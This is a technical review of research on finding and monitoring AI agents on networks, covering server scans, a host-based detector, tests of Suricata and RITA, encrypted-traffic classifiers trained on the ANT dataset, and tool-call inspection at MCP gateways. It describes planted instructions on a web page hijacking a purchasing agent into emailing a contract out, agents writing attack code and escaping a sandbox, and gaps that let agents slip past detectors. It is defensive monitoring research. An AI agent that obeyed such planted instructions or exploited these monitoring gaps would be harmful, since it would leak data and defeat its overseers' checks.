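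The best evidence on how such servers appear and disappear comes from *Ollama in the Wild* (2026). Xu, Li and colleagues scanned port 11434 on every public IPv4 address once a day from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026. They asked each Ollama server that responded for its model list and software version, and sent no prompts. Scans failed on three days, leaving 362 days of data.

The number of open addresses rose from 10,473 on the first day to a peak of 16,821 in April, fell to about 11,500 by July and was 16,059 on the last day. Over the year, 152,137 different addresses answered, more than nine times the last day's figure. On an average day, about 775 addresses appeared and 761 disappeared.

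| How long an address answered | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 5 days |
| Only one day | 26.4% of addresses |
| 90 days or more | 10.3% |
| 180 days or more | 4.4% |

These figures count addresses, so a server that changes its address is counted twice. Still, they suggest that occasional scans find the long-lived servers but miss many others. A weekly scan has a one-in-seven chance of catching a server that is open for a single day. Tool servers may be just as short-lived. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 41.6% of the internet-facing MCP servers it had confirmed were gone about 72 hours later. Of those it tested, 91.8% did not use OAuth, the standard login method for such services.

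Servers that stay open rarely get updates. For five known security flaws, Xu and colleagues found that at most 2.9% of the addresses that started with a vulnerable version had installed the fix by the end of the year. An inventory should therefore record the version as well as the address. It should also cover rented machines, because ten cloud and hosting providers accounted for nearly 47% of all daily sightings.

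Xu and colleagues could not see servers behind firewalls, on IPv6 or on ports they did not scan. A scan from inside the organisation's network can find some of these, but no scan from another machine can reach a server that accepts requests only from its own machine, which is Ollama's default when installed directly. Following the standard instructions for running Ollama in a Docker container opens it to every network the machine is on, which may be how some owners expose a server by accident.

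### Checks on the machines themselves

Agents also leave evidence on the computers they run on. Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program by Canale and Soulis, looks for it once an hour by checking running programs and their connections, recent DNS lookups, installed software and configuration files. It reports a probable agent when a program connects to a known model service and has also started a command shell.

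They tested it on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents, which contacted real services with invalid keys and ran harmless commands. They also ran nine benign workloads. Three were "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as the agents but contacted an ordinary service, such as a software package index. The other six were developer tasks, such as installing a package or compiling a program. They ran each case five times and compared the method with three simpler rules.

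| Detector | What it flags | Agents flagged, of 12 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 | Agents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name list | Programs with the name of a known AI tool | 0 | 0 | All, since none was a commercial product |
| Interpreter rule | A script interpreter with a connection to port 443 and a shell | 9 | 4 | Local model, browser, renamed interpreter |
| Any-program rule | Any program with a connection to port 443 and a shell | 10 | 4 | Local model, browser |
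| Agent Detector | A known model service, or other signs of AI software | 12 | 0 | None in most runs |

The two behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a package installation. They missed the agent with a local model because it sent its requests to port 11434 on its own machine and made no outside connection to port 443. They also missed the browser agent, which connected to Anthropic's service on port 443 but controlled Chrome directly, because both rules require the agent to open a shell. Agent Detector caught the browser agent only because Anthropic has its own addresses. If the provider had been behind a shared network, the connection alone would have been too weak a sign to count.

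Agent Detector's perfect score partly reflects how it was tested. Canale and Soulis had changed two of its rules after seeing errors on the same cases, and with only 12 agents the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 0.74 to 1. The tool missed two of the agents in two runs out of five. Its main weakness was timing, because Windows keeps DNS lookups only briefly. When the researchers held 12 connections to shared-network providers open for six minutes, Agent Detector could no longer link any of them to its provider after 295 seconds. In 40 scans at random moments, it caught an agent that worked in short spells only 15 times.

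The host check also missed three cases completely: an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop, and one that used an unlisted relay. Network records could help find the first two if the laptop was on the firm's network. Both agents would leave a flow record and usually a DNS lookup, and the firm's DNS server can keep its log for months. Both methods would probably miss the agent that used the unlisted relay. The host check can find the local models and tools that a network sensor misses.

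An attacker with administrator rights can turn off the host check. Canale and Soulis recommend an alert for any machine that has sent no scan report for more than a day. A machine that contacts a model provider while its host check lists no AI software is also worth investigating.

### The privacy cost

Researchers studied traffic shape to warn about eavesdroppers, but a defender who uses the same fingerprints learns the same things about employees. Pouryousef and colleagues knew which model was in use and saw only its encrypted replies, yet they identified the category of a user's prompt, such as code or summarisation, 67.4% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues inferred people's occupations from the agents they used. For 49 real users, the right one of 12 occupational groups was among the system's top three guesses 69.1% of the time, against about 25% for three random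 guesses.

Host checks expose less content, but they link each finding to a person. Agent Detector never reads prompts or conversations, but its hourly reports together show when someone works with an agent. Canale and Soulis advise European employers to assume they need a formal data-protection assessment before installing it. In France, firms with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council.

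Providers can protect users from traffic analysis by padding or grouping the pieces of a streamed answer, but this would also weaken a defender's fingerprints based on traffic shape. Destination names, scans and host checks would still work. They also don't require a firm to store packet traces, which a thief could analyse just as the firm does.

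## Trying standard intrusion detection tools on agent traffic

Once a security team knows where its agents are, the easiest next step is to try the intrusion detection tools it already runs. Two open-source programs cover the usual approaches. Suricata compares traffic with signatures of known attacks, and RITA (Real Intelligence Threat Analytics) looks for beacons, the regular check-ins malware makes to an attacker's server. In a 2026 test on simulated agent traffic, neither raised a useful alarm. However, RITA gave both the agent traffic and the simulated malware a score of zero, so the test is weak evidence about agents.

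### Signatures and beacons

According to Suricata's *Rules Format*, a rule has three parts: the action to take, a header giving the protocol, addresses, ports and direction, and a list of options that describe the traffic to match. The manual's example raises an alert when a machine inside the network sends an outside server a web request with a particular word in the URL. Most teams write few rules themselves and load a ready-made set, such as the free Emerging Threats Open collection.

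A precise rule causes few false alarms, but attackers can often evade it with a small change. *RITA*, a page by the tool's developer, Active Countermeasures, gives the example of VSagent, a security-testing tool that hides its commands in an encoded web form field and checks in every 30 seconds. A defender could write a rule for that field, but the attacker could then move the commands to another one. The check-ins are harder to eliminate because the infected machine still has to request commands.

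RITA looks for those check-ins in connection logs made by Zeek, a widely used network monitoring program. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026), which presents a rival detector, found that Zeek alone is not enough when it ran Zeek's default scripts on recorded traffic from the Neris botnet. Every alert pointed to the infected machine, but recall was low, and Zeek logged much of the botnet's behaviour without raising an alert.

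A beacon connects to its server, checks for instructions, disconnects and repeats this after a set delay. Attackers usually add jitter, a random change to the delay. In Cobalt Strike, an attack framework that both security testers and criminals use, a 30-second delay with 25% jitter produces gaps between 22.5 and 30 seconds.

Active Countermeasures' *Analysis Overview* explains how AC-Hunter, a related product from the same company, scores each pair of machines with at least four connections. The score gives equal weight to how regular the timing is, how uniform the data sizes are, how uniform the connection lengths are, and the shape of the histogram of connections. RITA's settings, listed in pkg.go.dev's *config* (2024), include weights for the same four parts.

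Many harmless programs also beacon. Active Countermeasures' *Are Beacons Evil* (2021) mentions software updates, database replication and monitoring probes, and advises defenders to put expected beacons on an allow list. A high beacon score is therefore a reason to investigate a connection, and most of the harmless causes are easy to check.

### Measuring regularity

The timing part rests on two statistics of the gaps between connections. Let Q1, Q2 and Q3 be the quartiles, so that a quarter of the gaps are shorter than Q1, half are shorter than Q2 and three quarters are shorter than Q3. Bowley skewness measures how lopsided the gaps are:

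$B = \frac{Q_1 + Q_3 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}$

Median absolute deviation (MAD) measures how spread out they are. It is the median distance of the gaps from their own median:

$\mathrm{MAD} = \mathrm{median}(|x_i - \mathrm{median}(x)|)$

A 60-second beacon might produce gaps of 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 seconds. The quartiles are 59, 60 and 61, so the skewness is (59 + 61 − 120) / 2 = 0. The distances from the median are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and their median, the MAD, is 1 second. If every gap were exactly 60 seconds, the skewness formula would give 0/0, and the software would have to treat that as zero.

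A few extreme values have little or no effect on either statistic. Active Countermeasures published sample output from an older version of RITA for a training exercise, and it includes a pair of machines with only 24 connections. Most were half an hour apart, but the gaps varied by as much as 12 hours. Skewness and spread were still zero, and the pair scored 0.833 out of 1.

The 2026 test modelled an agent's timing with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of each gap follows a bell curve. The curve had a mean (μ) of 1.5 and a standard deviation (σ) of 0.5. The quartiles of a bell curve lie 0.6745 standard deviations either side of its centre, so the agent's quartiles in seconds are

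$Q_1 = e^{1.5 - 0.337} = 3.20, \quad Q_2 = e^{1.5} = 4.48, \quad Q_3 = e^{1.5 + 0.337} = 6.28$

and the skewness is (3.20 + 6.28 − 8.96) / (6.28 − 3.20), or about 0.17. Half of the gaps lie within 1.47 seconds of the median, so the MAD is 1.47 seconds. For any lognormal distribution, the skewness formula simplifies to tanh(0.337σ). The mean drops out, so a slower model would leave the skewness unchanged. To reach a skewness of 0.5, σ would have to be about 1.6, more than three times the value in the test.

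The table adds two comparisons. One is a beacon with 25% jitter, whose gaps are spread uniformly between 45 and 60 seconds. The other is the test's model of routine automation, whose gaps are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 (taken here as seconds).

| Timing | Q1 | Median | Q3 | Bowley skewness | MAD | MAD as a share of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-second beacon, gaps of 58 to 62 | 59 | 60 | 61 | 0 | 1 | 2% |
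| 60-second beacon, 25% jitter | 48.75 | 52.5 | 56.25 | 0 | 3.75 | 7% |
| Agent | 3.20 | 4.48 | 6.28 | 0.17 | 1.47 | 33% |
| Routine automation | 2.88 | 6.93 | 13.86 | 0.26 | 4.81 | 69% |

The agent's gaps are less lopsided than the routine automation's. Their spread is smaller than the jittered beacon's in seconds but much larger relative to the typical gap. A tool that compares spread with the typical gap should therefore give an agent a lower timing score than a beacon, while one that measures spread in seconds might give the agent a high score.

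### The MCP testbed

Sohail (2026), in *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, set out to learn whether standard tools would mistake harmless MCP traffic for command and control or let it pass. The test used no real agents. A Python program sent requests to a mock tool server, with timing and sizes drawn from eleven profiles:

| Kind of traffic | Profiles | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Human browsing | 1 | Irregular |
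| Routine automation | 1 | Irregular, exponential gaps |
| Simulated command and control | 2 | Nearly constant gaps; one profile sent about ten requests a second |
| MCP agents | 7 | Lognormal gaps, constant machine-speed requests with and without 20% jitter, a burst followed by a pause, and variants in web protocol, browser label and response size |

The human control is weaker than it looks because it lacks the long pauses and sudden bursts of real browsing. Sohail drew its time gaps from a Weibull distribution with a shape of 1, which is the same as an exponential distribution.

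Sohail ran each profile under three conditions: encrypted traffic, encrypted traffic that a proxy decrypted for inspection, and unencrypted traffic. Each combination ran five times for 60 seconds, producing 165 minutes of traffic. Suricata used the full Emerging Threats Open set of 44,236 rules, and RITA scored the connections afterwards from Zeek's logs.

Suricata raised no actionable alerts on any MCP profile. Its only alerts, averaging 0.25 per run, came from two profiles in the unencrypted runs, and Sohail traced them to a header the traffic generator had omitted. (Five runs with whole numbers of alerts cannot average 0.25, so the figure may cover only four runs.) RITA scored every profile 0.0 under every condition, and Sohail's threshold for action is 0.8. Sohail concludes that neither tool can detect MCP traffic and that attackers would not need to disguise it.

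### Why the zeros prove little

None of the MCP profiles represented a hijacked agent, so raising no alarm was the correct result, and the test could measure false alarms but not recall. Sohail reasonably argues that a hijacked agent could send traffic with the same outward pattern. If it did, flow records alone would not reveal the hijacking, but this conclusion rests on that assumption, not on the RITA scores.

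A more basic problem with the scores is that the experiment had no working positive control, meaning a case that the tool should certainly detect. Without one, a score of 0.0 could simply mean that something is wrong with the set-up. The two command-and-control profiles could have been positive controls, but they also scored 0.0. Sohail explains that each run left fewer than 12 connection records, too few for RITA to compute a score, and that RITA reports 0.0 in such cases.

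That explanation probably covers the agents too. The faster attack profile sent about 600 requests a minute, so it could have left fewer than 12 records only if many requests shared a connection. Sohail gives no connection counts for the MCP profiles, but their requests may have shared connections in the same way. Even if every request had opened its own connection, the lognormal agent would have made only about 12 connections in a minute, because its average gap was 5.1 seconds. The company documents a minimum of four connections, so runs with 4 to 11 records should have received a score unless Sohail's copy of RITA had a higher minimum.

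Sohail instead attributes the agents' zero scores to high skewness and spread, which would lower RITA's score. But the agent's skewness of 0.17 is not high, and the MCP profile sent constant machine-speed requests, which should have looked very regular. Timing is also only one of the four parts of the score, so irregular gaps alone would not normally reduce the total to exactly zero. Browsing, malware and agents all scored zero, which suggests that RITA never had enough data to score any of them.

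Sohail separately ran RITA on a published recording of command-and-control traffic, which gave a reference line at 0.85. This suggests that the software worked, but it does not show that RITA could detect a beacon in one-minute runs inside the testbed.

Suricata had no working positive control either. The attack profiles copied the timing of malware but not its content, so no rule had anything to match. The result is still useful as a small test of false alarms, in which more than 44,000 rules caused almost none on this traffic. It doesn't measure how many attacks on agents Suricata would miss.

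### What a sound repeat needs

The runs should be much longer. Active Countermeasures' *Intro to RITA v5!* explains that each hour RITA searches the previous 24 hours of traffic. A beacon that connects every 60 seconds makes 1,440 connections in that time but only one or two in a one-minute run. RITA also has settings for the minimum number of hours needed for the connection-length part of the score and for one form of the histogram part.

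For *Malware of the Day*, Active Countermeasures ran Cobalt Strike beacons in a laboratory and published one-hour and 24-hour recordings, which are suitable positive controls. With a 30-second delay and no jitter, 2,859 of an expected 2,880 connections in a day came exactly 30 seconds apart. RITA rated this beacon Critical, its highest level, and gave the same rating to one with 25% jitter. RITA also raises its rating for oddities besides regular timing, such as a browser label that no other connection on the network uses, so a repeat should report the beacon score separately from the final rating.

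| Traffic to include | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The published beacon recordings | Whether this copy of RITA detects a known beacon |
| The same beacons, generated inside the testbed | Whether the testbed records connections properly |
| A request written to match a loaded rule | Whether Suricata works under each condition; a rule about content should fire only where the traffic is readable |
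| Software updates, database replication, monitoring probes | How often ordinary automation causes alarms |
| Real agents doing normal work | How often agents cause alarms |
| The same agents after a simulated hijacking | Recall |

The researchers should also publish the number of connections behind each score and write "not scored" instead of 0.0 for pairs that RITA could not score. Using real agents matters because whether each call opens a new connection depends on the client software. A simulated agent that reuses connections differently would get a different score.

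Longer runs might even reverse the result. RITA's sister product has separate detectors for very frequent connections, which it automatically treats as severe, and for connections that stay open for more than an hour. An agent that keeps one connection to its model provider open all day, or calls a tool several times a second, could set off either detector. A team that tested agents for only a minute would not see these false alarms until after deployment.

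RITA also adjusts a connection's rating according to how recently the destination first appeared and how many of the organisation's machines contact it. Both checks could help detect hijacked agents, because several of the recorded attacks involved new destinations. However, RITA applies them only when it monitors a network continuously and switches them off for packet recordings, so testing them would require a network with some weeks of history.

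### Writing rules for tool calls

Suricata could do more with rules written for agents. These rules need decrypted traffic, so the sensor has to sit behind a gateway or proxy. In the testbed's inspected condition, the sensors could read the requested method names and the terminal commands, database queries and file paths in the arguments. Suricata can match text in a web request's headers and body, and it supports regular expressions.

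MCP's tool-name header makes some rules simple. For example, the purchasing agent needs a contract lookup and a web fetch, so a rule could alert when that agent's address calls any other tool. Another rule could search the arguments of every call for the usual locations of login keys and cloud credentials. Neither rule needs training data, and an analyst can see at once why either one fired.

Simple text matching can miss someone who controls the agent's software and puts one tool name in the header and another in the body, so a careful rule would compare the two. Sohail proposes scripts for Suricata or Zeek that follow the whole exchange and look for unusual arguments, too many remote commands or signs of data theft. A team would have to set the command limit separately for each agent, since a coding agent may run hundreds of commands in a normal afternoon.

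A hijacked agent could also do damage with permitted tools and ordinary-looking arguments, for example by sending a real contract to the wrong supplier. Fixed rules would miss this, so researchers have also trained detectors on the content of tool calls.

Sohail also suggests adding an agent-specific label to the TLS handshake, so that a gateway could recognise agent traffic without decrypting it. The label would mainly help with inventory and with deciding which connections to inspect. Malware could copy the label, an unapproved agent could leave it out, and clients that encrypt their opening message would hide it from the network.

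## Classifying agent sessions from encrypted traffic

Many organisations cannot decrypt everything their agents send, but a classifier can work from metadata alone. Li and colleagues tested 13 such classifiers on their dataset ANT (Agent Network Traffic). All 13 had accuracy above 90%, but seven missed more than half of the malicious sessions.

### Turning packets into numbers

Most classifiers need an input of fixed length, while a packet trace may hold ten packets or a million, so researchers have to choose what to keep. Suppose the purchasing agent makes a short model call and then looks up the contract. Leaving out the packets that set up the connections, a sensor might record this:

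| Packet | Time (s) | Connection | Direction | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | model provider | out | 1,400 |
| 2 | 0.01 | model provider | out | 1,400 |
| 3 | 0.80 | model provider | in | 120 |
| 4 | 0.83 | model provider | in | 110 |
| 5 | 0.90 | tool server | out | 600 |
| 6 | 0.95 | tool server | in | 900 |

The same six packets look quite different to different classifiers:

| Input | What the six packets become |
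|---|---|
| Flow statistics: packets, bytes, median gap, duration | Model provider: 4, 3,030, 0.03, 0.83. Tool server: 2, 1,500, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Directions | +1, +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, then zeros |
| Signed times | 0, +0.01, −0.80, −0.83, +0.90, −0.95, then zeros |
| Bursts | 2,800 bytes out, 230 in, 600 out, 900 in |
| Half-second windows | First: 2 packets and 2,800 bytes out. Second: 1 packet and 600 bytes out, 3 packets and 1,130 bytes in |

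Zhang and colleagues cut each trace into 1,800 time windows of equal width. For window $w_j$ and direction $d$, they counted the packets and added up their sizes $s_i$:

$N_d(j) = \sum_{i} \mathbb{1}(t_i \in w_j,\ d_i = d), \qquad B_d(j) = \sum_{i} \mathbb{1}(t_i \in w_j,\ d_i = d)\, s_i$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Two counts for each of two directions in each of 1,800 windows give 7,200 inputs to a neural network, which can detect patterns such as a large upload followed by a pause and a slow stream back.

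Pouryousef and colleagues identified models from traffic with 94.2% accuracy using burst measurements, but only 30.2% using total volume and direction alone. Defenders who want to use these classifiers therefore usually have to store packet traces, not just flow records.

### One connection or the whole session

The purchasing agent's six packets belong to two connections, while real sessions in ANT averaged about 89 connections. A flow classifier scores each connection separately, so classifying a whole session requires a rule for combining the scores.

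Averaging the scores can hide a single bad flow. If one flow scores 0.99 and the other 88 score 0.05, the average is 0.06 and nobody gets an alarm. Majority voting needs at least 45 suspicious flows out of 89. Flagging a session whenever any one flow looks bad has the opposite problem. With a false positive rate of 1% per flow, and assuming the errors are independent, the share of harmless sessions that raise an alarm is

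$1 - 0.99^{89} \approx 0.59$

Li and colleagues tried four rules for combining each flow classifier's predictions and kept the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set of sessions held back for such choices. For detecting malicious sessions, they chose averaging for two classifiers and majority voting for three.

A session classifier reads the packets from all connections as one sequence, so it can also learn from the order of events across them. There is some evidence that the extra connections help. The classifier that Zhang and colleagues built had a macro-F1 of 0.824 when it read only the main connection between the user and the agent service, and 0.866 when it read all the traffic the interaction triggered, including downloads from other companies' sites. Pouryousef and colleagues studied agent teams whose members coordinate through a central planner, and identified the kind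 of task 78.0% of the time from one agent's traffic and 85.9% of the time from the traffic of up to four agents. Both results are only indirect evidence about detecting compromise.

Whole sessions are harder to classify, however. The session classifiers in ANT come from website fingerprinting, which tries to identify the site someone is visiting over an encrypted connection. According to *PersonaFingerprint* (2026), such classifiers score almost perfectly on synthetic data, but most of this research assumes short, scripted visits. Agent sessions can be much longer. ANT's 104 GB of traffic averages 33 MB per session, or at least 22,000 packets at the usual maximum size of 1,500 bytes. A few large downloads may inflate that average, but the classifiers use only the first 3,000 to 10,000 packets, so they could not detect a session that turned malicious later.

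Dividing the whole session into a fixed number of windows avoids the cut-off, but the defender can't compute the windows until the session ends. The researchers also knew which connections belonged to which session because they ran the agents themselves. A defender who has to reconstruct the sessions could easily mix up two agents running on the same machine.

### How the ANT dataset was made

Li and colleagues ran three command-line coding agents in five configurations. They paired Claude Code with models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Anthropic, OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, and Alibaba's Qwen Code with Qwen3.6-Plus. The agents ran on two rented cloud servers, one in China and one abroad, and completed 3,114 sessions. Most of the 20 tasks came from public benchmarks, and the team grouped them into five scenarios:

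| Scenario | Tasks | Examples | Test sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data work | 4 | Fix a bug in a real repository; analyse a dataset | 35 |
| General knowledge questions | 6 | Search the web and combine facts | 72 |
| Scientific evidence | 5 | Check a claim against published papers | 60 |
| Operating applications | 2 | Use a shopping site; manage email and a calendar | 22 |
| Cybersecurity misuse | 3 | Write attack code; escape a restricted Python environment; attack a practice website | 20 |

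All the malicious sessions come from the three misuse tasks. The team ran these tasks in isolated containers, left the models' safety training in place, and discarded sessions in which the model only refused. Discarding these sessions could have skewed the data. If some models refused more often than others, the remaining malicious sessions would come mostly from the more compliant models, and a classifier might partly learn to recognise those models.

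The researchers also hid IP addresses from the classifiers, which makes the comparison fairer because a classifier could otherwise memorise the address of the practice website. But a classifier without addresses cannot detect a new destination, which was a clue in several of the recorded attacks. A working detector should probably combine destination addresses with the traffic features these classifiers used.

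ANT also labels the individual steps within each session. DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the agents' logs and described the purpose of each message, which produced 3,295 different labels. The researchers clustered these into 47 groups, such as "search", "file reading" and "SQL injection", cut the traffic into 40,049 matching segments, and checked a sample by hand. The groups are fairly loose, with an average silhouette score of about 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean better-separated clusters. Clustering again from different random starting points gave an agreement score of about 0.51, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no better than chance. Some of the errors in recognising steps may therefore be errors in the labels.

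### High accuracy and low recall

Only 20 of ANT's 209 test sessions were malicious, so accuracy depends only weakly on recall:

$\text{accuracy} = \frac{20 \times \text{recall} + 189 \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})}{209}$

A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.904, and catching all 20 adds only 20/209, or 0.096. Every useful difference between the classifiers falls within that range.

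| Classifier | What it reads | Accuracy | Malicious sessions caught, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | Nothing | 0.904 | 0 |
| FlowLens | Four statistics per flow | 0.923 | 4 |
| YaTC | Header bytes of each flow | 0.928 | 5 |
| NetMamba | Header bytes of each flow | 0.928 | 5 |
| TFusion | Packet sequences, with flow and host statistics | 0.933 | 6 |
| TrafficFormer | Packets or bursts of each flow | 0.933 | 6 |
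| AWF | Directions, 3,000 packets of the session | 0.904 | 3 |
| Var-CNN | Directions and gaps, 5,000 packets | 0.943 | 8 or 9 |
| NetCLR | Directions, 5,000 packets | 0.952 | at least 10 |
| BAPM | Directions, 8,500 packets | 0.957 | at least 11 |
| TMWF | Directions, 10,000 packets | 0.962 | at least 12 |
| ARES | Traffic in 20-millisecond windows, 10,000 packets | 0.971 | at least 14 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | Directions, 5,000 packets | 0.976 | 17 |
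| Tik-Tok | Signed times, 5,000 packets | 0.981 | at least 16 |

The minimums follow from each classifier's accuracy. Tik-Tok's accuracy of 0.981 means it made four errors in 209 sessions, so it missed at most four malicious ones. Var-CNN made 12 errors, so it caught at least eight malicious sessions. Li and colleagues report that more than half of the 13 classifiers had recall below 0.5. Var-CNN must be the seventh, because every other classifier outside the six lowest made too few errors to fall below that level.

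The five flow classifiers caught between four and six malicious sessions. They raised no false alarms, so a lower alarm threshold might have caught more with few false alarms. The team used validation accuracy to choose both the rule for combining flow scores and the version of each session classifier to keep, which probably made the classifiers too cautious. With more than nine harmless sessions for every malicious one, accuracy favours a classifier that rarely raises an alarm. Tuning for F1 or balanced accuracy might have produced better detectors from the same data.

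Reading whole sessions seems to help, but it does not guarantee a good result. Deep Fingerprinting reads only the order of outgoing and incoming packets, without their sizes or times, and still caught 17 of the 20 malicious sessions. AWF also reads only directions and caught three, the worst result. It reads fewer packets and is one of the older designs, and the test cannot separate those two explanations. The ranking at the top is also uncertain, because detecting one more or one fewer malicious session changes recall by five percentage points.

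### Why web attacks are easier to detect

Recall differed sharply between tasks, which the overall figures don't show. YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer detected nearly all the attacks on the practice website, but none of the sessions in which the agent wrote attack code or tried to escape the Python environment. TFusion and TrafficFormer each detected six sessions, so the test set probably held about six web attacks and 14 sessions of the other two kinds. A classifier that recognised only web attacks would have a recall of about 0.30 on this test set. If 15 of these 20 sessions had been web attacks, the same classifier would have had a recall of 0.75.

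Attacks on websites produce network traffic because the agent has to send requests to scan for pages, enter database commands into forms and try to insert scripts. These requests may also make up a large share of the session's flows, which would explain why majority voting worked for these attacks.

When an agent writes malicious code, the model server sends the code in an encrypted reply and the agent saves it to a file, so an observer sees only a model call. A 200-line program that steals passwords takes up about as many bytes as a harmless one of the same length. Running the code might produce revealing traffic, but the ANT task was only to write it. An attempt to escape a restricted Python environment also happens on the agent's own machine, and its result leaves the machine only as part of the next encrypted model call.

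A few signs remain, such as the repeated attempts to get past a restriction, extra model calls and changes of strategy that Li and colleagues mention. These are visible only across a whole session, which may be why the session classifiers Tik-Tok, NetCLR, ARES and BAPM did relatively well on all three misuse tasks. But an agent fixing a difficult bug also makes repeated attempts and extra model calls, so a defender who relied on this pattern would need to know how often it occurs in ordinary coding work.

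### Recognising scenarios and steps

The same classifiers had more trouble telling the five scenarios apart, with accuracies from 0.431 to 0.727. Always guessing the most common scenario would score 0.344. NetMamba was the most accurate, although it had caught only five malicious sessions, so a classifier's performance on one task is little guide to its performance on the other. The most common confusion was between scientific evidence and general knowledge questions. Across all 13 classifiers, 35.1% of the predictions for evidence sessions were "general knowledge". In both scenarios the agent searches, reads and writes an answer, and a little under 60% of the traffic is with the model server.

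Model calls carried much of the useful information. Retraining the eight session classifiers on model calls alone raised average accuracy by 5.56 percentage points, while removing the model calls lowered it by 4.31 points. Background traffic apparently makes it harder to recognise the kind of work an agent is doing. Discarding that traffic could hurt misuse detection, however, because a web attack shows up mainly in the agent's traffic with its target.

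The classifiers were even less accurate at recognising individual steps. All eight session classifiers sorted 2,101 test segments into the 47 groups, with accuracy between 0.355 and 0.462. Guessing "search" every time would score 0.251. The ten most common groups made up 72% of the segments but at least 91% of each classifier's correct answers. The steps a defender would most like to recognise are mostly rare. The test set had 50 segments of SQL injection, but only eight of probing a restricted environment, five of attempting an exploit and two of trying to bypass a restriction. The classifiers also received segments that had already been cut out using the agent's logs, which a network observer would not have.

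### Obedient agents and familiar tasks

ANT's malicious sessions come from agents that obeyed a user's harmful instructions, not from hijacked agents. These sessions have a harmful purpose from the first packet, which gives a classifier thousands of packets of evidence, whereas a hijacking might add only one small upload to an otherwise normal session. A recall of 0.85 on ANT is therefore not an estimate of the share of hijackings a classifier would catch.

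*ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a real hijacking. The researchers inserted attack code into tools from 109 real MCP servers without changing how the tools appeared to the agent, so an agent set off the attack by using a tool normally. Their detector judged one tool call at a time and reached an F1 of up to 0.995 with a false positive rate of 0.8%. It had far more information than the ANT classifiers because a proxy decrypted the web traffic first. The attacks were also easier to detect because the researchers kept only those that left verifiable signs in the captured traffic, which would exclude anything like ANT's code-writing task.

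ANT's other weakness is how it splits training and test data. The team divided the sessions at random within each task, so all three misuse tasks appear in both sets. A classifier could learn what an attack on this practice website looks like, or what this set of coding prompts looks like, without learning anything about attacks in general. The team's analysis of the step labels shows that the tasks are distinctive. The scenario accounted for 35% of the variation in the mix of steps between sessions, and the task within the scenario accounted for another 23%.

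Pouryousef and colleagues could identify a prompt's category from the encrypted request alone 51.7% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing, because their prompts differed in length between categories. They treated this as a shortcut and based their main result on the replies. They also held out whole prompts from training, or whole tasks for agent teams, so the classifiers were tested on new examples of familiar kinds of work.

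ANT's data would allow a stricter version of that test. Researchers could train a classifier on two of the three misuse tasks, test it on the third and on harmless tasks it had never seen, and repeat this for each misuse task. A classifier that had learned only to recognise web attacks would probably miss nearly all the sessions in which the agent wrote attack code.

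## Inspecting tool calls at a gateway

If planted instructions on the supplier's price page made the purchasing agent email the contract to an outside address, an observer without decryption keys would record one more short exchange with a tool server. A gateway would record the outside address and the contract's text.

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much the text of tool-call arguments and responses helps detect attacks. A neural network that used only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments reached an AUROC of 0.640. With that text, the same kind of network reached 0.917. Boosted decision trees, a much simpler method, reached 0.975 on the same text.

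### What it costs to read tool calls

Many organisations run an MCP gateway for reasons other than security. Agents connect to a single address, and the gateway holds the login credentials and passes their calls on to the tool servers. Without a gateway, each agent has to keep track of its own tool servers and credentials, which *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes as unsustainable for a large company.

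The gateway is also a valuable target, because an attacker who takes it over can read every call and use every credential it holds. LiteLLM, one of the seven gateways that Zheng and colleagues compared, was the program on the Amazon machine that ended up mining cryptocurrency. Traffic that agents aren't set up to send to the gateway is harder to read, because the defender has to install a certificate on the agents' machines so that a proxy can pose as each outside site. Anyone who steals the matching key could also pose as those sites. Neither method captures calls to tools that run on the agent's own machine.

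The delay that inspection adds depends on the method. *MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a proxy that checks messages in up to three stages. Matching text patterns took about 2 milliseconds but caught only 39% of the attacks in the paper's test. A neural network took 55 milliseconds, and the full pipeline, which adds a language model as judge, averaged 456 milliseconds. A coding agent that makes 200 tool calls in a session would wait an extra 11 seconds for the neural network, or 91 seconds for the full pipeline.

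The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. The gateway inspects whole contracts, emails and database records, including many that have nothing to do with an attack. Where rules forbid reading them, Zavrak suggests falling back on the metadata version, which has an AUROC of 0.640.

### From a session to a verdict

Zavrak's detector watches tool calls without interfering and judges each session once it has ended. If the purchasing agent's web fetch and email tool both go through the gateway, the hijacked session contains three calls:

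| Call | Tool | Arguments | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | contract lookup | supplier's name | contract record, about 3,600 characters |
| 2 | web fetch | address of the price page | page text, about 24,000 characters |
| 3 | email | outside address, contract text | "sent" |

The detector first turns the session into a graph with one node for each call. It links consecutive calls, and it also links two calls if text from the start of one response reappears in the arguments of a later call. The second kind of link is meant to show data moving between tools, such as a contract moving from the database to an email. However, the rule skips responses longer than 1,000 characters to avoid accidental matches, so it would not link the contract lookup to the email here.

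Next, a small language model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 converts each call's arguments into a sentence embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It does the same for the response, giving 768 numbers per call. The model gets only the first 512 characters of each text, about 2% of the price page. The embedding would not reflect instructions planted further down, so the detector would have to rely on their effect on the email.

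Sessions differ in length, so the detector then pools the calls into one list of fixed size. For a session with calls $h_1, \dots, h_n$, it takes the mean and the maximum of each number across the calls and joins the two lists:

$z = [\,\mathrm{mean}(h_1, \dots, h_n),\ \max(h_1, \dots, h_n)\,]$

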